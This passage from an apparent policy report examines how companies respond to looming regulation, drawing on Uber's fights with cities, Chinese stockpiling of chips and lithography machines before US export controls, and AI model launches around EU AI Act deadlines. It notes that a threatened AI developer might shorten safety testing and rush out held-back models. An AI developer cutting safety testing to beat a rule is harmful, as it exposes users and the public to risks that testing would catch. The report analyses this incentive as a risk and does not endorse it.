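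The crash probably best explains the lack of investment in 1883 and 1884, when even companies outside the Act could hardly raise money. The Act became more important by 1886 and 1887, when the technology had improved and investors were ready to fund suppliers on better terms. It plausibly delayed public supply by a few years, which is a large effect given that no authority could force a purchase for 21 years.

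### What an AI developer has already paid for

An AI company under threat of takeover would have the same two incentives as an oil company. It can use the models and chips it already has, and it must decide whether to pay for more. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on American data centers over four years. Money already spent on such a project is a sunk cost, which the company cannot recover by changing its plans, but the company can still redirect money it has not yet spent or promised.

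| Cost | Is it sunk? | Likely response to a takeover threat |
|---|---|---|
| Completed training runs, including failed experiments | Yes | Sell or release finished models sooner |
| Chips the company owns | Partly, since it can resell them | Move them to work that pays off before the takeover |
| Finished data centers and power connections | Mostly, though the company may find a tenant | Keep them running |
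| Computing contracts the company cannot cancel | Yes, even if payment is due later | Use the computing power already promised |
| Half-built data centers | Only the part already spent or promised | Usually finish them |
| Future training runs, including staff and electricity | No | Start only those that can pay off in time |
| Data centers not yet started | No | Delay or cancel them |

The hypothetical oil well's figures could also describe a group of AI chips that costs 100 and earns 30 a year for five years. If the government is certain to take the chips without payment after three years, their earnings until then are worth 82 today, so a company should not buy them. If it will take them after four years, those earnings are worth 106, and buying them is still profitable. The company would therefore stop buying chips between three and four years before the takeover, but it would keep using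 those it already had.

Projects under construction would respond more slowly. Suppose the company has already spent 60 of the 100 when it learns it will have only three years of earnings. Finishing the project costs another 40 and brings in 82, so the company finishes it. Construction could stay high for a year or two after a threat appears, even if companies have stopped planning new sites.

Long's reason for pumping faster applies only partly to AI. A barrel of oil sold today cannot be sold again next year, but a company can sell access to the same model in both years. The company also gains nothing by leaving chips idle, since it cannot recover an unused hour of computing. If it already runs its chips around the clock, it cannot use them much more.

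The threat of a state takeover can give an AI developer a reason to release any finished model it has held back, shorten safety testing that was due to run for several more months, and move chips from research that will take years to pay off to work that earns money now. These steps need little new investment, so a developer could take them while spending on data centers was falling.

Whether a company invests also depends on where the money comes from. Under the Sanders share tax, private owners who put 100 of new money into a data center with earnings worth 130 would keep only 65 after the government took half the shares. Waiting would not help, because the bill also charges companies for later share issues. A developer that depends on new investors could run short of money, as British electricity suppliers did. A company with plenty of cash might still invest, because the government would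 also take half of any cash left in the business. Its owners could avoid that loss by paying themselves dividends first.

For now the effect on investment is probably small. Congress has not passed any of the takeover or shutdown bills, and a 2 percent yearly chance of losing everything lowers the value of the example project only from 130 to 123. If a takeover law became likely, a developer's response would depend heavily on the length of the notice period. With a year's notice, it could do little about the computing power it had already bought, but it could release models early. With five years' notice, it could cancel most of its planned data centers.

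## Ride-hailing growth before enforcement

An AI company that releases a model early gains users early, and those users can make a government less willing to enforce its rules. Uber tested this in many cities with its ride-hailing app. Most of these cities already limited who could carry paying passengers. Uber had until officials applied those rules to its new kind of business or wrote new ones, usually with no announced deadline.

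### Growing too big to ban

The law article *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) gave this strategy its name. A regulatory entrepreneur enters a business in which changing the law is a significant part of the plan.

A company using this strategy starts selling where the law is unclear or hostile. Uber reportedly ignored an order to stop in San Francisco, its first city. The company then grows as fast as it can, even at a loss. Uber once cut fares in San Francisco and Los Angeles by 25 percent and paid drivers the difference. When officials act, the company asks its users to object. After Virginia's motor vehicle department told Uber to stop, Uber sent customers the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds wrote in within days. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone.

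Barry and Pollman point out that a credible promise not to enforce the existing law is as good for the company as a new law. Such a promise lowers p, the chance of enforcement in the earlier example.

They expected the strategy to suit businesses that can add users cheaply, reach them easily and appeal to both affluent and ordinary people. The type of law also matters. A company can treat a fine as a business cost, but prison terms for executives are a serious deterrent. Payment companies were more cautious because some states make it a felony to transfer money without a license. National laws and federal courts are also harder to influence, since judges appointed for life have little reason to fear a company's customers. Napster, a music-sharing service, and Aereo, which streamed broadcast television, both lost copyright cases in federal court and went bankrupt.

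### New York in 2015

In 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed a cap on New York's for-hire vehicles, the category that includes Uber's cars. Uber offered free rides to a protest at City Hall and ran advertisements in which drivers described how the work supported their families. A "de Blasio" button in its app showed a 25-minute wait for a car and took users to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days.

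De Blasio withdrew the plan days before the vote because the City Council would not support it, according to WRAL's *3 Years Ago, Uber Beat Back a Cap on Vehicles*. Pressure came from Governor Andrew Cuomo, who had spoken against the cap, as well as from Uber's users.

### Austin in 2016 and 2017

Uber had less success when it put the question to voters. In December 2015 the city council of Austin, Texas, required ride-hailing drivers to pass fingerprint background checks. A group backed by Uber and its rival Lyft gathered 65,000 signatures in three weeks and forced a referendum on the rule. The companies spent $8.6 million on the campaign, the most expensive in the city's history, according to *Uber, Lyft set to leave Texas city over fingerprinting rule* (2016). WTSP reported that their opponents spent just over $100,000.

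On May 7, 2016, Austin voters kept the fingerprint rule by 56 percent to 44 percent. Only about 17 percent of eligible voters took part, according to Austin Monitor's *Prop 1 ride-hailing measure is soundly defeated* (2016), so many people who liked the service evidently did not care enough to vote for it.

Both companies stopped operating in Austin two days later. The Institute for Justice, which opposed the rule, put the number of idle drivers at about 10,000 in *Over 10,000 Uber and Lyft Drivers Not Working* (2016). Riders still had other services, including Get Me, which had promised to stay whatever the result (Community Impact, 2016). It was also possible to run a ride-hailing business with fingerprinting. Uber was still operating in Houston under a similar rule, although it was threatening to leave (Mekelburg, 2016).

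*The Texas Hammer* (King, 2017) describes how the companies then took their fight to the Texas legislature. In May 2017 the state enacted House Bill 100, which replaced city rules on ride-hailing with statewide ones and did not require the fingerprinting that Austin voters had refused to drop. Uber and Lyft returned to Austin the same month.

### London from 2017

On September 22, 2017, Transport for London refused to renew Uber's license, which was due to expire eight days later. It ruled that the company was not "fit and proper" to hold one, according to EMTA's *Licensing decision on Uber London Limited* (2017). The regulator's concerns included how Uber reported serious crimes and checked drivers' backgrounds.

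Butler and Topham (2017) reported that more than 500,000 people signed a petition against the decision within a day. Three days after the refusal, Trusted Reviews (2017) reported 750,000 signatures. Transport for London did not reverse its decision, and the mayor, Sadiq Khan, replied to the petition that the regulator had decided independently.

Uber kept operating because the law allowed it to during an appeal, as IBTimes UK's *Uber launches appeal against London ban* explained. In its written argument for the June 2018 hearing, Uber London (2018) now accepted that the refusal was justified, apologized for past mistakes and pointed to "far-reaching changes" since then. The court gave it a 15-month license. Transport for London refused a longer one in November 2019, and Uber again kept operating during its appeal until a court granted it an 18-month license in September 2020.

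The petition may have made officials more willing to negotiate, but Uber itself argued that it deserved a license because of its reforms. London therefore kept the service and got much of the conduct it wanted. A regulator might count that as a success, even though the original refusal never stopped Uber from operating.

### New York's cap in 2018

Uber's victory in New York lasted three years. WRAL reported that the city had 63,000 for-hire vehicles in 2015 and more than 100,000 by August 2018. That growth brought Uber more riders but also more opponents. Drivers were competing for fares, and one study found that for-hire vehicles in the central business district were empty 40 percent of the time. At least six taxi drivers had killed themselves within several months, and friends and relatives blamed the difficulty of earning a living. This time Cuomo did not oppose a cap, and the council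 approved one 39 to 6 on August 8.

The cap stopped most new licenses for a year but in effect exempted every car already licensed. Corey Johnson, the council speaker, repeatedly said that the number of vehicles on the road would not change.

Drivers rushed to apply for licenses before the cap. AFP's *Over 7,000 apply for New York for-hire license ahead of cap* reports 7,434 applications in the six days between the vote and the mayor's signature. Before the cap, more than 2,000 vehicles had been joining the fleet each month, or about 400 every six days, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission. The comparison is rough because the commission did not have to approve every application.

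A year later the city had about 120,000 for-hire vehicles, 5,000 more than before. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance's *NYTWA Comments on TLC Proposed Rulemaking* (2019) attributed the increase to the backlog of applications. The earlier pace would have added at least 24,000 vehicles in a year, before subtracting those that left the fleet, so the rush offset only part of the cap's effect. The city kept extending the cap, and by February 2023 the number of licensed vehicles had fallen to 99,328, although the pandemic probably caused much of that decline.

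### The electric-vehicle rush of 2023

The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission reopened licensing for electric cars on October 19, 2023. The Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents drivers, sued to stop the new licenses because it feared that more cars would reduce their incomes. On the evening of November 8, a judge ordered the commission to stop accepting applications at 9 a.m. on November 13. The commission promised in *Industry Notice #23-09* (2023) to process every application that arrived by then.

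The City (2023) reported that the commission had been receiving 100 to 150 applications a day and had 1,746 when the judge acted. Another 5,943 arrived by noon that Friday, less than two days later. One brokerage in Queens stayed open around the clock to help drivers apply. The commission received about 9,700 applications in total and issued about 8,100 licenses, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Implementation and impact of the Green Rides EV for-hire vehicle license program* (2024).

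About 8,000 applications arrived in four and a half days. At the earlier daily rate, they would have taken 53 to 80 days. Many of the drivers had ordered electric cars before the judge's order, so much of the rush probably consisted of applications that would have come later anyway. But if the judge had closed applications at once, the total would have stayed near 1,746. The short delay in closing them led to a burst of the licenses the lawsuit was meant to prevent, and the commission later blamed the lawsuit for the rush.

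Individual drivers received 93 percent of the licenses. One applicant was paying $450 a week to rent a licensed car and wanted his own. The drivers' motive had little to do with making a ban harder to enforce. The early applicants mostly kept their licenses. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission (2025) found that 93 percent of the 14,770 ordinary for-hire licenses issued since May 2023, which include the early applicants' licenses, were still in good standing in June 2025.

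### What protected Uber

"Lock-in" can mean that customers find it hard to switch, that voters would object to losing a service, or that a company's assets are difficult to unwind.

Uber's riders and drivers could easily switch to competitors. A rider can keep two apps on one phone, and "#DeleteUber" became popular in January 2017 after some people accused the company of trying to profit from a taxi protest. After the 2018 cap, Uber planned to keep expanding in New York by recruiting drivers from other companies.

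Voters who would object were more useful, but unreliable. They helped in Virginia and in New York in 2015, where politicians could end the dispute quickly by backing down, but they did not prevent Austin's fingerprint rule, London's refusal or the 2018 cap. Uber has also continued to lobby conventionally. *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (Jefferson, 2026) reported that an Uber-backed group spent $12.7 million lobbying New York State in the first half of 2026, more than any other interest.

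The assets hardest to unwind were the drivers' cars, which many had borrowed to buy. Revoking their licenses would have left thousands of people in debt, which is probably one reason the New York council never tried. This protected the fleet Uber already relied on but did not entitle it to a larger one. In Austin, Uber had few assets of its own to unwind, so it could leave within two days, as it had threatened, and return just as easily a year later.

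### Users of AI systems

AI companies meet Barry and Pollman's business conditions at least as well as Uber did. They can add users quickly, message them inside the product, and draw them from every income group. The legal conditions are much less favorable to them. All four bills in Congress would apply nationwide, so a company could not start in a friendly city or ask a state to overrule a hostile one. The Sanders and Casar ban also carries prison terms. A shutdown order under the Kill Switch Act would stay in force while officials reconsidered it, whereas Uber kept operating in London throughout its appeals.

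AI customers would vary more than Uber's did in how easily they could switch. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters could move to another in minutes, but a hospital that had built its records system around one company's model might need months to test a replacement, and would have a strong reason to ask the government for more time. If an order stopped only one company's model, many casual users would probably move to a rival, as riders could in Austin. If it stopped every leading model, they would have no rival to move to and more reason to object.

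A pause on training new systems would provoke less resistance than a shutdown because it would take nothing away from current users. New York's cap was similar in that riders could still call the same cars the next day. Gaining users before a pause would therefore give a developer little protection from it.

Popular support is also weaker evidence against a rule when other people bear the harm. Barry and Pollman give the example of a town that relaxes its pollution limits on a river that flows through other cities. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) takes a more favorable view of companies that defy the law, because doing so can create a chance for democratic feedback. Uber's popularity showed officials that people wanted more rides than taxis were providing. But finding a chatbot useful at work doesn't show people whether it could help someone build a weapon.

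### A ban and a change of owner

Users have much less reason to resist a takeover, because a change of owner need not interrupt the service. India's nationalized banks kept most of their staff. Under the Sanders share tax, a chatbot could work as before on the day the Treasury received its shares, and the immediate loss would fall on existing shareholders. None of the governments in the Uber cases tried to take over the company, so this difference is an inference from what users stand to lose.

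A user base protects a company more when its users would resist a change of owner. In the earlier example, state control cost the company 60, and entrenchment reduced the chance of enforcement from 0.8 to 0.3, which cut the expected loss by 30. If users hardly resisted a change of owner, the chance might fall only to 0.7, which would cut the expected loss by 6. Spending 10 to win those users would be worthwhile in the first case, but in the second only if they were also profitable customers.

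Entrenchment could even make a takeover more likely. A government that is afraid to switch off a system hospitals depend on may decide that owning it is the only practical way to control it.

Some customers would still object. A foreign bank might not want directors appointed by the American government near its data. But it could move to another supplier, which would reduce the company's value without stopping the transfer. Employees might have more influence, because a government that takes a company's shares cannot make its researchers stay. A company that feared a takeover more than a ban would therefore have reason to spread its shares among staff and small investors, who would lose money in a takeover and might vote accordingly. It could also sign contracts that let customers or suppliers leave if its ownership changed. Either step would do more to deter a takeover than giving away a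 chatbot to millions of people.

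## Chip purchases before export controls

In the clearest rush in AI so far, Chinese technology companies saw American limits on AI chips and chipmaking equipment coming and bought both before the limits took effect. Uber had gained users to make officials reluctant to enforce a rule, but the Chinese companies had no such influence in Washington.

### Four rounds of controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the U.S. Department of Commerce, decides which exports need a license. Since October 2022, it has used that authority to limit the computing power available to Chinese AI developers. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the controls as clear in direction but uneven in pace.

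| Rule | Main items restricted | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips; equipment for advanced chip factories | Nvidia disclosed a license order for both chips five weeks earlier; little warning for equipment |
| October 17, 2023 | Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips; more equipment | Press reports from June; a month's formal notice for chips, which the government cut to six days for Nvidia |
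| December 2, 2024 | High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors; more equipment | Press reports from the summer; about four weeks' formal notice for memory |
| April 2025 | Nvidia's H20 chip | Press reports from January; no formal notice |

After the first rule, Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, made the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections between chips to stay under the limit. When the second rule tightened the limit to cover those chips, Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the new one.

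Buyers of chipmaking equipment had a longer warning. Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. It is also the main maker of the next best, immersion machines, which shine deep ultraviolet light through a film of water. The United States needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict their own toolmakers, and the three reached a deal in January 2023. In *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, the Washington think tank CSIS expected the two allies to take months to publish their rules. The Dutch rules appeared in June and took effect in September, so Chinese buyers had about seven months after the deal to buy machines.

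Those rules covered only ASML's better immersion machines. South China Morning Post's *How latest US chip export controls exposed China's weak link* reported that the American rule of October 2023 would also restrict shipments of an older model, the NXT:1980Di. But ASML said after talks with American officials that the rule applied to "a limited number of advanced production facilities", according to Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government bans even simpler chipmaking tools from export to China*. Other Chinese factories could keep buying the older model. In September 2024 the Netherlands began requiring licenses for it too, which left the Chinese government "dissatisfied", according to Tom's Hardware's *China vexed at expansion of ASML chip tool export controls*.

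### Orders for chips and memory

In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800 chips, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year. They had also ordered $4 billion of Nvidia chips for delivery in 2024. The October rule came into force before the 2024 deliveries, so the companies never stockpiled most of the $5 billion of chips they had ordered.

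The gap between orders and deliveries was also wide for the H20. The Information reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of these chips in the first three months of 2025. Nvidia's filings show H20 sales of $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended on April 27, and another $2.5 billion that the restriction kept it from shipping. The two periods differ slightly, but buyers seem to have received less than a third of what they ordered. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and supply commitments it could no longer use.

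Fear of a ban was only one reason for the H20 orders. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that became very popular, and many Chinese companies wanted chips to run it. The American government said in July that it would allow H20 sales again, so companies that had missed the April cutoff had another chance to buy the chips.

The best public figure for China's purchases of high-bandwidth memory covers only Samsung. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups had been stockpiling Samsung's memory since early that year, and that China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's revenue from it in the first half. Demand for this memory was growing quickly everywhere, so only part of that 30 percent can have been buying ahead of export controls.

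### Machines bought before they were off limits

Purchases of lithography machines are better documented, because the machines are few, expensive and visible in customs data. *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit* (Centre for European Reform, 2023), by the economist Sander Tordoir, attributes a surge in Chinese imports from the Netherlands to a buying spree "before the drawbridge gets pulled up". China accounted for 46 percent of ASML's sales in the third quarter of 2023 and 48 percent of sales at Lam Research, an American toolmaker, according to a post on SemiWiki, a chip industry forum.

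A U.S. House committee later collected figures from the toolmakers. It found that China's share of ASML's immersion machines rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024, SpaceWar reported.

The Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a research group that wants a complete ban on sales of immersion machines to China, estimates that 343 of the machines have been delivered there since 2012, according to WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026). Of these, 270 were the NXT:1980i model. Chinese companies bought about 90 NXT:1980i machines in 2024 and 89 in 2025, roughly as many each year as in all the years before 2024. The two years' purchases cost more than €11.6 billion. ASML's published accounts are not detailed enough to confirm these numbers, though they show unusually large sales to China.

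Much of this appears to have been ordinary growth. ASML said its 2023 sales to China largely filled old orders. It had filled less than half of Chinese demand in previous years and could catch up when customers elsewhere postponed deliveries. Those postponements also raised China's share of sales without any extra Chinese buying.

Dry lithography machines, an older type without the water film, offer a comparison because the controls mostly left them alone. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that China bought most of ASML's dry machines in both 2023 and 2024. If fear of the immersion rules were the only cause of China's purchases, sales of dry machines should have risen much less. The comparison is imperfect, since a new factory needs both kinds and buyers may have expected Washington to restrict dry machines next. But China was building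 many factories at the time, with heavy state support. In 2024 most of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue came from state-owned companies, and CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* says China's drive to replace foreign equipment began long before the controls.

All 89 machines bought in 2025 were purchased after the Dutch license requirement took effect in September 2024, so those sales presumably had Dutch approval. The buyers may still have been rushing to get ahead of a stricter rule.

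Uninstalled machines would be the best evidence of stockpiling. SemiWiki's post described large amounts of foreign equipment beyond what China needed for current or near-future production, and Gerke's *China hortet ASML-Technik* reported in September 2026 that the hoard would cover several years of expansion. But *Lithography War*, a pseudonymous essay on the chip industry by @lithos_graphein (2026), put the number of advanced machines operating in China at about 350. If that figure and the count of 343 deliveries are both roughly right, almost none are in storage. WinFuture noted that it was unclear how many of the better machines were still running. China did buy equipment early, but nobody has shown how much.

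### The price of buying early

An export control applies to sales, so buyers can keep using chips they bought before it took effect, much as the Pacific fleets kept their earlier catch.

The estimates from the Centre for Technology & Statecraft imply a price of about €65 million per machine. At 5 percent interest, buying a machine three years early adds about €10 million to the cost, ignoring storage. If the machine would eventually earn its owner €50 million more than its price, buying early is worthwhile when the chance of losing access is above about 20 percent. By 2023, a Chinese chipmaker had good reason to think the chance was higher.

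AI chips are usually a poor thing to stockpile because newer ones soon outperform them. Export controls made this less of a problem in China by keeping the newer chips out. A company that expected to be able to buy only H20s later, or nothing, had reason to buy A800s while it could.

Export controls on EUV machines began before any had reached China, so Chinese companies had no stock to use while they tried to develop their own. ASML had needed 17 years and €6 billion to bring EUV to market. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, judged controls most effective on equipment that had never reached China, EUV in particular.

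### How long a stock lasts

Stockpiled memory runs out the fastest, because a factory uses up each stack in building one AI processor, and production stops when no stacks are left. A finished processor can work for years. In December 2024, 14 months after the United States restricted H800 chips, DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them.

A lithography machine can print new chips for much longer if someone maintains it. *The Lithography Loophole*, published by the American Enterprise Institute in April 2026, estimated that older machines already in China could print millions of high-end dies (the individual pieces of silicon that become chips) that year.

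ASML's engineers still service many of these machines, which gives the United States and its allies some influence over equipment that China has already bought. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) argued that cutting off regular maintenance would significantly degrade China's immersion machines within a year. China would then have to choose whether its few experienced lithography engineers should repair old machines or develop new ones. The degradation may take longer if Chinese companies have also stored spare parts, which sales figures for whole machines would not show.

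### Whether the purchases blunted the controls

AEI thinks the loophole could undermine American chip controls as a whole. It notes that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has already sold chips that compete with the leading ones and is developing a more advanced process that would let Huawei make near-frontier AI processors without foreign approval. The process would cost much more than the equivalent at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

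Those machines also came through channels other than early purchases. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* estimated that a network of factories linked to Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. The article described a restricted factory connected to an unrestricted one next door by a bridge for carrying silicon wafers. IAPS also found that Huawei had used affiliated companies to get around the rules. A ban without notice would have prevented the early purchases but left these routes open.

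Other critics think the controls hurt the United States by pushing China to make its own equipment. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) reported one such finding. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made a similar prediction about a new American bill, although ASML would lose sales if the bill passed. CSIS and CNAS answer that China had already decided to replace foreign equipment and would have tried anyway. Their answer is convincing about China's goal but less so about its pace, because Chinese toolmakers gain customers when chipmakers cannot buy from ASML.

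China still makes few immersion chipmaking machines of its own. Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* gave targets of about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Even 20 is less than a quarter of the number Chinese companies reportedly bought from ASML in 2025, so the imported machines will matter a great deal for the next few years. They have given China time and a large supply of chips somewhat behind the best, though the lack of EUV keeps those chips expensive to make. The controls have slowed China less than their designers hoped, and the stockpile of imported machines is one of several reasons.

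### New rules and new purchases in 2026

The bill Dassen criticized is the MATCH Act, which members of both chambers of Congress introduced in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined* reported that the bill would ban sales of immersion machines to five Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei, and servicing of the machines they already have. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. @lithos_graphein wrote that by late November the bill was part of the Senate's defense bill and covered immersion sales to all of China.

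A servicing ban would remove much of the built-in exemption, because owning a machine would no longer guarantee that it kept working. Chinese companies that expect the ban therefore have reason to stockpile spare parts and get their own staff trained during the notice period, which began no later than April.

ASML's sales show no obvious rush to buy machines this year. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the company expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026. China's share of the systems ASML delivered was 41 percent in 2024 and 33 percent in 2025, according to WinFuture. We would expect such a decline if companies had moved purchases forward, but the AI boom has also raised ASML's sales to other countries, which lowers China's share even if its purchases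 hold steady.

The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix are increasing equipment spending at their memory plants in China through 2027, while their future access to Western tools is becoming less certain (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*). They may be trying to finish upgrades before a rule stops them, or they may simply be meeting demand for memory.

BIS filed the newest AI chip rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect only three days later. The rule restricts Chinese companies' renting of American chips in other countries' data centers, which earlier rules had left open. BIS (2026) described the aim as preventing companies from using remote access to get around limits on physical shipments. Exporters now need a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center that provides companies headquartered in China with more computing than the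 equivalent of roughly 760 H100 chips. The rule also requires licenses for most advanced chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, but excludes many American-owned buyers.

Data centers that already served Chinese customers above that level have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Goods in transit when the rule took effect can qualify for a separate 30-day exemption. A customer who rents has much less to stockpile than one who buys. A data center could still try to stay below the level by splitting its Chinese customers among several sites, but the rule counts sites together if they share work over a network.

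Chinese buyers have reason to expect more controls. Tao (2026) reported in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Global Times) that White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett had promised tighter controls if the government confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, Rhodium Group considered a middle path between dealmaking with China and strict enforcement the most likely outcome. The next limit could therefore arrive at almost any time, which gives buyers a reason to keep extra stock permanently.

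### Chips abroad and companies at home

A state-control trigger would apply to a company within the government's reach. The United States could not send officials to Shanghai to collect lithography machines, but it could take over a data center in Texas and every chip inside. Stockpiling would not protect the owners under the Sanders share tax, because chips that a developer had bought early would belong to a company half owned by the Treasury, just like chips it bought later.

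Export controls limit a buyer's access to new chips but not its use of the chips it already has, whereas a pause on training large models would limit the training. A developer that had stockpiled chips could still use them to run existing models during a pause, but they would help it train a new one only if they arrived early enough for it to finish training before the pause began.

The closest equivalent to an exported machine is a model whose weights the developer has published. Anyone can download the weights and run the model without the developer's help, whereas a lithography machine needs servicing from its supplier. A government that later took over the developer could stop it from publishing another model, but could not recall the copies already on other people's computers.

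## Model releases and the dates of the EU AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024, giving AI developers more than a year to prepare for its requirements on general-purpose models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks. Since August 2, 2025, developers have had to meet these requirements for any new general-purpose model they offer in the EU. For models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, they have until August 2, 2027. If developers valued the extra two years, releases should have clustered in the weeks before the 2025 date, as Chinese chip orders did before the American export controls.

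Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power under the Act to demand information from developers, test their models and ask them to recall a model. It can also fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not let anyone take over a company, and the recall power is the closest it comes to a state-control trigger.

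### What Article 111 exempts

Article 111 gives developers of general-purpose models "placed on the market before 2 August 2025" until August 2, 2027 to comply. The table follows the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 111*.

| Product | Cutoff for the exemption | Effect of the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply |
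| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | August 2, 2026 | Developers have until December 2, 2026 to start marking the output as AI-made |
| High-risk systems, such as hiring software | The date the high-risk rules begin | The rules never apply unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems meant for public authorities | The date the high-risk rules begin | Developers and users have until August 2, 2030 to comply |
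| AI in the EU's own large IT systems | August 2, 2027 | The systems must comply by December 31, 2030 |

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model reaches the EU market when its developer first offers it there, even if it launched earlier in the United States. The developer can offer it through a chatbot, an app, a download or a cloud service.

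Developers keep changing their models after launch, so the value of the exemption depends on when a changed model counts as a new one. The Commission treats a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training, which builds its general abilities. The model legally remains the same through any later changes by the original developer, so it keeps the exemption. A new pre-training run produces a new model, which has no exemption.

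Companies that modify another developer's model face a stricter test. They normally take on duties of their own if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is 2 × 10^25 operations for a model trained with 6 × 10^25. The duties cover only the modification, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya advises that the company must comply immediately, even if the original model is exempt. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025) notes that earlier drafts applied the one-third test to original developers too. The final version limits it to companies that modify another developer's model, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) also points out.

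A developer that wanted the exemption therefore only needed to put a first version of a newly pre-trained model on the EU market by August 1, 2025, and could then improve that model for two years. Clifford Chance thought the guidelines supported this reading but didn't settle it. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The guidelines also came out on July 18, only 15 days before the cutoff. Until then, developers did not know whether updating a model would end its exemption. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025), published earlier that month, argued that every modified version of an exempt model should also be exempt, and reported that governments were discussing postponing the whole regime. A developer had little reason to launch early when both the exemption's scope and the cutoff date were in doubt.

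### Launches in 2025

The table lists the main new models that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI launched in 2025. It counts previews from the day outsiders could use them. It leaves out smaller and specialized models, and versions that only run an existing model for longer.

| Month | Launches | Models |
|---|---|---|
| January | 0 | None |
| February | 4 | Gemini 2.0 Pro, Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5 |
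| March | 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| April | 2 | GPT-4.1, o3 |
| May | 1 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| June | 0 | None |
| July | 1 | Grok 4 |
| August | 2 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| September | 1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| October | 0 | None |
| November | 4 | GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| December | 1 | GPT-5.2 |

Launches did not peak before August. The four companies made two launches in the three months before August and three in the three months starting that month. The busiest months were February and November. A looser definition of a launch would not change much. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of models, dates OpenAI's o3-pro to June 10, and including it would raise the June count to one.

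The count rules out a large rush by the leading American developers but not a small one. With only 17 launches in the year, the table could not show whether a company moved a single launch forward by two or three weeks. The fishing study used the waters around Kiribati's other islands as a comparison group, but there is no such group here because all four companies sell in Europe.

Chinese developers released a cluster of models just before the date. The programmer Simon Willison listed at least eight with downloadable weights that Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai released between July 11 and July 30 (Willison (2025)). But four of them were new versions of Qwen3 models that Alibaba had released in April, so they probably already had the exemption.

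The later behavior of Chinese developers also makes the EU date an unlikely reason for the timing of their releases. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. A year after that duty began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, although Alibaba, DeepSeek and several others had recently released models. Companies prepared to ignore the duty had no need to hurry their releases to postpone it.

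### Five days after the cutoff

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, five days after the cutoff. This timing is better evidence than the monthly count, because OpenAI could have launched a model that close to completion before the cutoff with little loss. In the earlier example of a hypothetical AI company, moving a launch by m months subtracted m² from a total value of 100. Launching six days earlier, or about 0.2 months, would subtract 0.04. The actual loss may have been larger if OpenAI needed the week for testing, but it could have offered an early version to a few European customers in July.

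OpenAI may have thought the exemption had almost no value, or expected GPT-5 to qualify anyway. If GPT-5 came from the same pre-training run as a model already on sale in Europe, the Commission's guidelines would treat the two as one model. Early in 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether newer models had to comply immediately, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. Anthropic has a stronger case for applying an older model's exemption to Claude Opus 4.1, which it released two days before GPT-5. A list of coding models on Hugging Face describes Opus 4.1 as a drop-in replacement for Opus 4, which Anthropic had launched in May.

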